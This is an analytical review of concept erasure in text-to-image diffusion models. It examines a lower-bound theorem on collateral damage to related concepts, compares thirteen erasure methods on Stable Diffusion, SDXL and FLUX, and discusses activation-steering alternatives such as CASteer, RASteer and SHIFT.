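Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a lower bound on how much a deletion must disturb other concepts. They pick one cross-attention layer and one denoising step, and write Φ(p) for the average activation that a prompt p produces there. A concept's activation region is the set of Φ(p) for all prompts whose images contain the concept. They widen each region to include every point within a distance ρ. The overlap coefficient of the erased concept is then:

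κ = (volume of its region that other concepts' regions also cover) / (volume of its region)

(This κ is unrelated to the share of agreeing labels in the work of Kumar and colleagues.) The bound uses three more quantities:

- ε is the tolerance of the erasure. No prompt may produce the erased concept with a probability above ε.
- γ is the disturbance, the average distance by which the edit moves Φ(p) for prompts about other concepts.
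- L limits how fast images can change. If an activation moves by a distance d, the probability that a given concept appears changes by at most L · d.

The theorem states that:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

The proof has three steps, shown here for horses:

1. A prompt that always produced a horse now does so with probability at most ε, so its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, and the edit moves activations there by the same distance.
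3. If at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts land in the overlap, their average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

Wang and colleagues give κ = 0.81, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.174 for horses, so the minimum disturbance is about 4.4 units. If κ is above zero, ε and γ cannot both be zero.

The theorem limits a distance between activations, not the quality of images. L caps how much the images can change when the activations change, but the images may change less than that or not at all, so the generator could still produce perfect images of donkeys when γ is large.

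### What the proof assumes

To check smoothness, Wang and colleagues altered prompts for ten concepts, with changes ranging from a synonym to an unrelated object. They compared the distance between activations with the change in the concept's probability according to CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The smoothness assumption held with L = 0.174 for all of the several hundred pairs. But each pair came from different prompts in the unedited model, while the proof compares the same prompt before and after the edit. An edit to later layers could remove horses without changing the activation at the chosen layer. No finite L would then satisfy the assumption, and the theorem would give no bound.

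The theorem also assumes that erasure moves every activation in the erased region by some minimum distance. In a test of six methods that erase "horse", activations for prompts about horses moved by 6 to 16 units on average. Every method moved activations for related concepts, such as ponies and donkeys, more than those for unrelated concepts, such as castles and cars. For the method TRUST, the averages were 15.8 units for horses, 8.8 for related concepts and 3.1 for unrelated ones. These results support the claim that disturbance spreads to similar concepts, but averages do not show that every prompt's activation moved by a minimum distance.

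The third step is the weakest because κ is a share of the horse region, while the step needs a share of the prompts about other concepts. If the other concepts' regions have a combined volume 100 times that of the horse region and cover 80% of it, then κ is 0.8. But if prompts spread evenly over those regions, only 0.8% of them land in the overlap. Wang and colleagues state that roughly even spreading is enough, but this example shows that it is not. Their measurements support this objection. The STEREO method moved related concepts by about 9.0 units and unrelated ones by 2.1, so the average over all other concepts reaches 4.4 only if about a third of them are as close to horses as ponies and donkeys are.

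The second step also has a gap, because a donkey prompt whose activation lies near the horse region does not have to change if it never produces a horse. An edit that acts only on the activation at that layer might have to move both horse and donkey prompts, but an edit earlier in the network can treat the words "horse" and "donkey" differently. Smoothness alone implies that a prompt which produces a horse with probability q must move by at least (q − ε)/L. The prompts that must change are therefore those whose images already contain the erased concept.

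### One model's geometry, or the data

The overlap coefficient varies with the model, the denoising step and the layer, though the ranking of concepts is more stable than the values. Wang and colleagues estimate it from 50 prompts per concept, as the share of the erased concept's activations that lie close to an activation of some related concept. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the estimate is 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles. In the larger SDXL, it is 0.72 for castles. Within Stable Diffusion v1.4, the castle estimate falls from 0.77 at the tenth denoising step to 0.27 at the twenty-fifth, and it ranges from 0 to 0.39 across layers.

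A model that separates concepts better could therefore have a lower bound, just as some language models' embeddings let Obliviator remove gender with less loss of useful information. A better model can't lower the bound in the base-rate theorem, because that bound depends on the gap between groups in the data. The theorem also limits errors directly.

A limit that does not depend on geometry exists for generators as well, and it follows from the definition of total variation. If a share q of the images for some prompt contain a horse before the edit, and at most a share ε do afterwards, then:

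TV(images before, images after) ≥ q − ε

When prompts described a horse's usual surroundings without naming the horse, the unedited model drew one 75.5% of the time, so robust erasure has to change most of those images. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) likewise describes entangled concepts as statistically dependent. But this limit doesn't require changing a picture of a donkey alone. A generator receives the prompt and is allowed to treat horses and donkeys differently, whereas a marginally invariant filter must treat its two groups the same.

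### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods for deleting the concepts dog, bear, horse, cat and castle from Stable Diffusion v1.4. CLIP assigned each image one of 65 labels. Direct erasure is the share of images not given the erased concept's label when the prompt names the concept. Indirect recovery is the share given that label when the prompt only describes a related context. Neighbour preservation is accuracy on related concepts as a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy. The table shows averages for six of the methods, in per cent.

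| Method | Direct erasure | Indirect recovery | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method averaged both above 90% on direct erasure and above 80% on neighbour preservation. TRUST, which changes only neurons associated with the erased concept, came closest, with 94.2% on erasure and 76.4% on preservation.

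Some methods trade off erasure and preservation better than others, though. SLD and RECE match STEREO's direct erasure to within half a point, have lower indirect recovery, and preserve more than three times as much of the neighbouring concepts. Methods that already existed could therefore have avoided about half of STEREO's damage.

The clearest example is castle, which AdvUnlearn erased from every direct prompt, with 1% indirect recovery, while preserving 83.1% of its neighbours, compared with 32.0% for STEREO. STEREO preserved only 1.8% of the neighbours of dog, and its neighbour preservation fell steadily across the five concepts as κ rose. Wang and colleagues tested five more concepts on four of the methods. Over all ten concepts, the rank correlation between κ and preservation is about −0.8 for STEREO but only −0.15 for ESD, a milder method. The theorem concerns robust erasure, so it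 is not contradicted by a weak correlation for a method that leaves the concept recoverable.

They also measured STEREO's disturbance directly. It rose from 75.9 units for castle's neighbours to 257.0 for dog's, almost exactly in proportion to κ. But they measured the disturbance at one layer and took κ from another. At the layer where they measured the disturbance, castle and cat have nearly the same κ (0.39 and 0.36), but the disturbance is three times as large for cat.

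### When a neighbour is the thing itself

The neighbours of "dog" in this test are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A model that has stopped drawing dogs should not draw labradors either, so STEREO's score of 1.8% may largely reflect successful erasure. The neighbours of "castle", such as palace and cathedral, are different kinds of building. The relationship between κ and damage may therefore come partly from how many neighbours are examples of the erased concept.

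Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, use a stricter definition of a neighbouring concept. When they erase "cat", they expect "kitten" to disappear too, and they measure damage on tigers and cheetahs. Accuracy on visually similar objects fell from 85.0% to about 65% for four of the five methods they tested. UCE kept it at 82.7%, but its images still showed the erased object 41.8% of the time. The study also covers artists, which Wang and colleagues did not test. After one artist's style was erased, accuracy on similar artists fell from 69.0% to between 22.8% and 61.0%. Erasure therefore damages related concepts even under the stricter definition.

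In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) also count every kind of car as part of "car". Across six erasure methods, accuracy on everything outside the erased concept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, and it fell most for the concepts closest to the erased one.

The damage to related concepts also depends on what the model learns to draw instead. Many methods train it to treat the erased concept's name as some other prompt, often an empty one. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that a closely related concept works better than an empty prompt. For example, redirecting "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel", another breed of dog, better preserved other concepts. The choice of replacement does not change κ, which is a property of the unedited model, so the extra damage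 from an empty prompt was avoidable. Bui and colleagues also found that two concepts, oboe and bell cote, deteriorated whichever concept they erased. The model already drew both poorly before the erasure, and overlap does not explain their decline.

### SDXL and FLUX

Wang and colleagues repeated only a small part of the comparison on newer models. They tested ESD on SDXL with three concepts, and neighbour preservation fell in the order κ predicts: 90.9% for cat, 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog.

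FLUX is a flow model, which learns a path from noise to image and processes text and image together in a transformer. In FLUX, ESD preserved only 35.6% to 40.5% of the neighbours of dog, cat and castle, but more than 95% of unrelated concepts. The damage to related concepts therefore recurred, but whether it depends on κ remains untested, because FLUX has no matching cross-attention layer and a substitute measure gave values near 1 even for airplanes and teapots.

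### Steering away from a concept

CASteer, a steering method for image generators, subtracts the part of each activation that points along the unwanted concept's direction. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *RASteer* that CASteer, at its default threshold, intervened on 65% of the activations from concepts it should have left alone and missed 21% of those from the erased concept.

Projecting the retained concepts out of the erasure direction protects them but can weaken the erasure, as with steering vectors in language models. Wu and colleagues therefore remove only a fraction 1 − o of the shared part, where o is the share of the direction's squared length that lies in the span of the retained concepts. If o is 0.5, the cosine similarity between the new vector and the original direction is 0.71 with full projection and 0.95 with partial projection. However, after partial projection, the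 new vector, scaled to unit length, still has a component of length 0.45 in the span of the retained concepts.

Choosing a better direction than CASteer's improved both the erasure of the target concept and the preservation of others. After the cartoon character Snoopy was erased from Stable Diffusion v1.4, CLIP still recognised it in 10.8% of images, compared with 35.0% under CASteer. CLIP recognised Mickey Mouse, which was meant to be preserved, in 99.6% of images, compared with 94.6% under CASteer.

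Raising the steering strength brings back the conflict between erasing some concepts and preserving others. When Wu and colleagues increased it from 1.5 to 4, recognition of erased artistic styles fell from 38.2% to 1.7%, but recognition of retained styles also fell, from 99.0% to 93.3%. For nudity, the strongest setting removed less than a moderate one, leaving 16 detected body parts instead of 4.

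*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) adjusts how strongly it steers FLUX according to how closely the prompt resembles the erased concept. When Snoopy was erased, its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its description, fell from 28.0 to 14.4. The scores of five retained concepts, including Mickey Mouse and dogs, fell by at most 1.3. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a similar benefit in a one-step image model, where steering at a fixed strength altered related and unrelated images equally.

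Adapting the strength to the prompt does not help when the concept and the rest of the picture come from the same prompt. In a separate test, Konovalova and colleagues removed hats, glasses and smiles from pictures of people. Tripling the steering strength cut the share of images that still showed the feature from 79.5% to 49.1%, but nearly doubled a measure of change in the rest of the image.

The adaptive method also works less well when a prompt does not name the concept. In a test on nudity, it reduced detections by about 90% for prompts that named the concept and by 73% for those that did not. The method was not tested against prompts optimised to evade it. Because the weights still contain the concept, the method protects only a service whose operator controls how the model runs.
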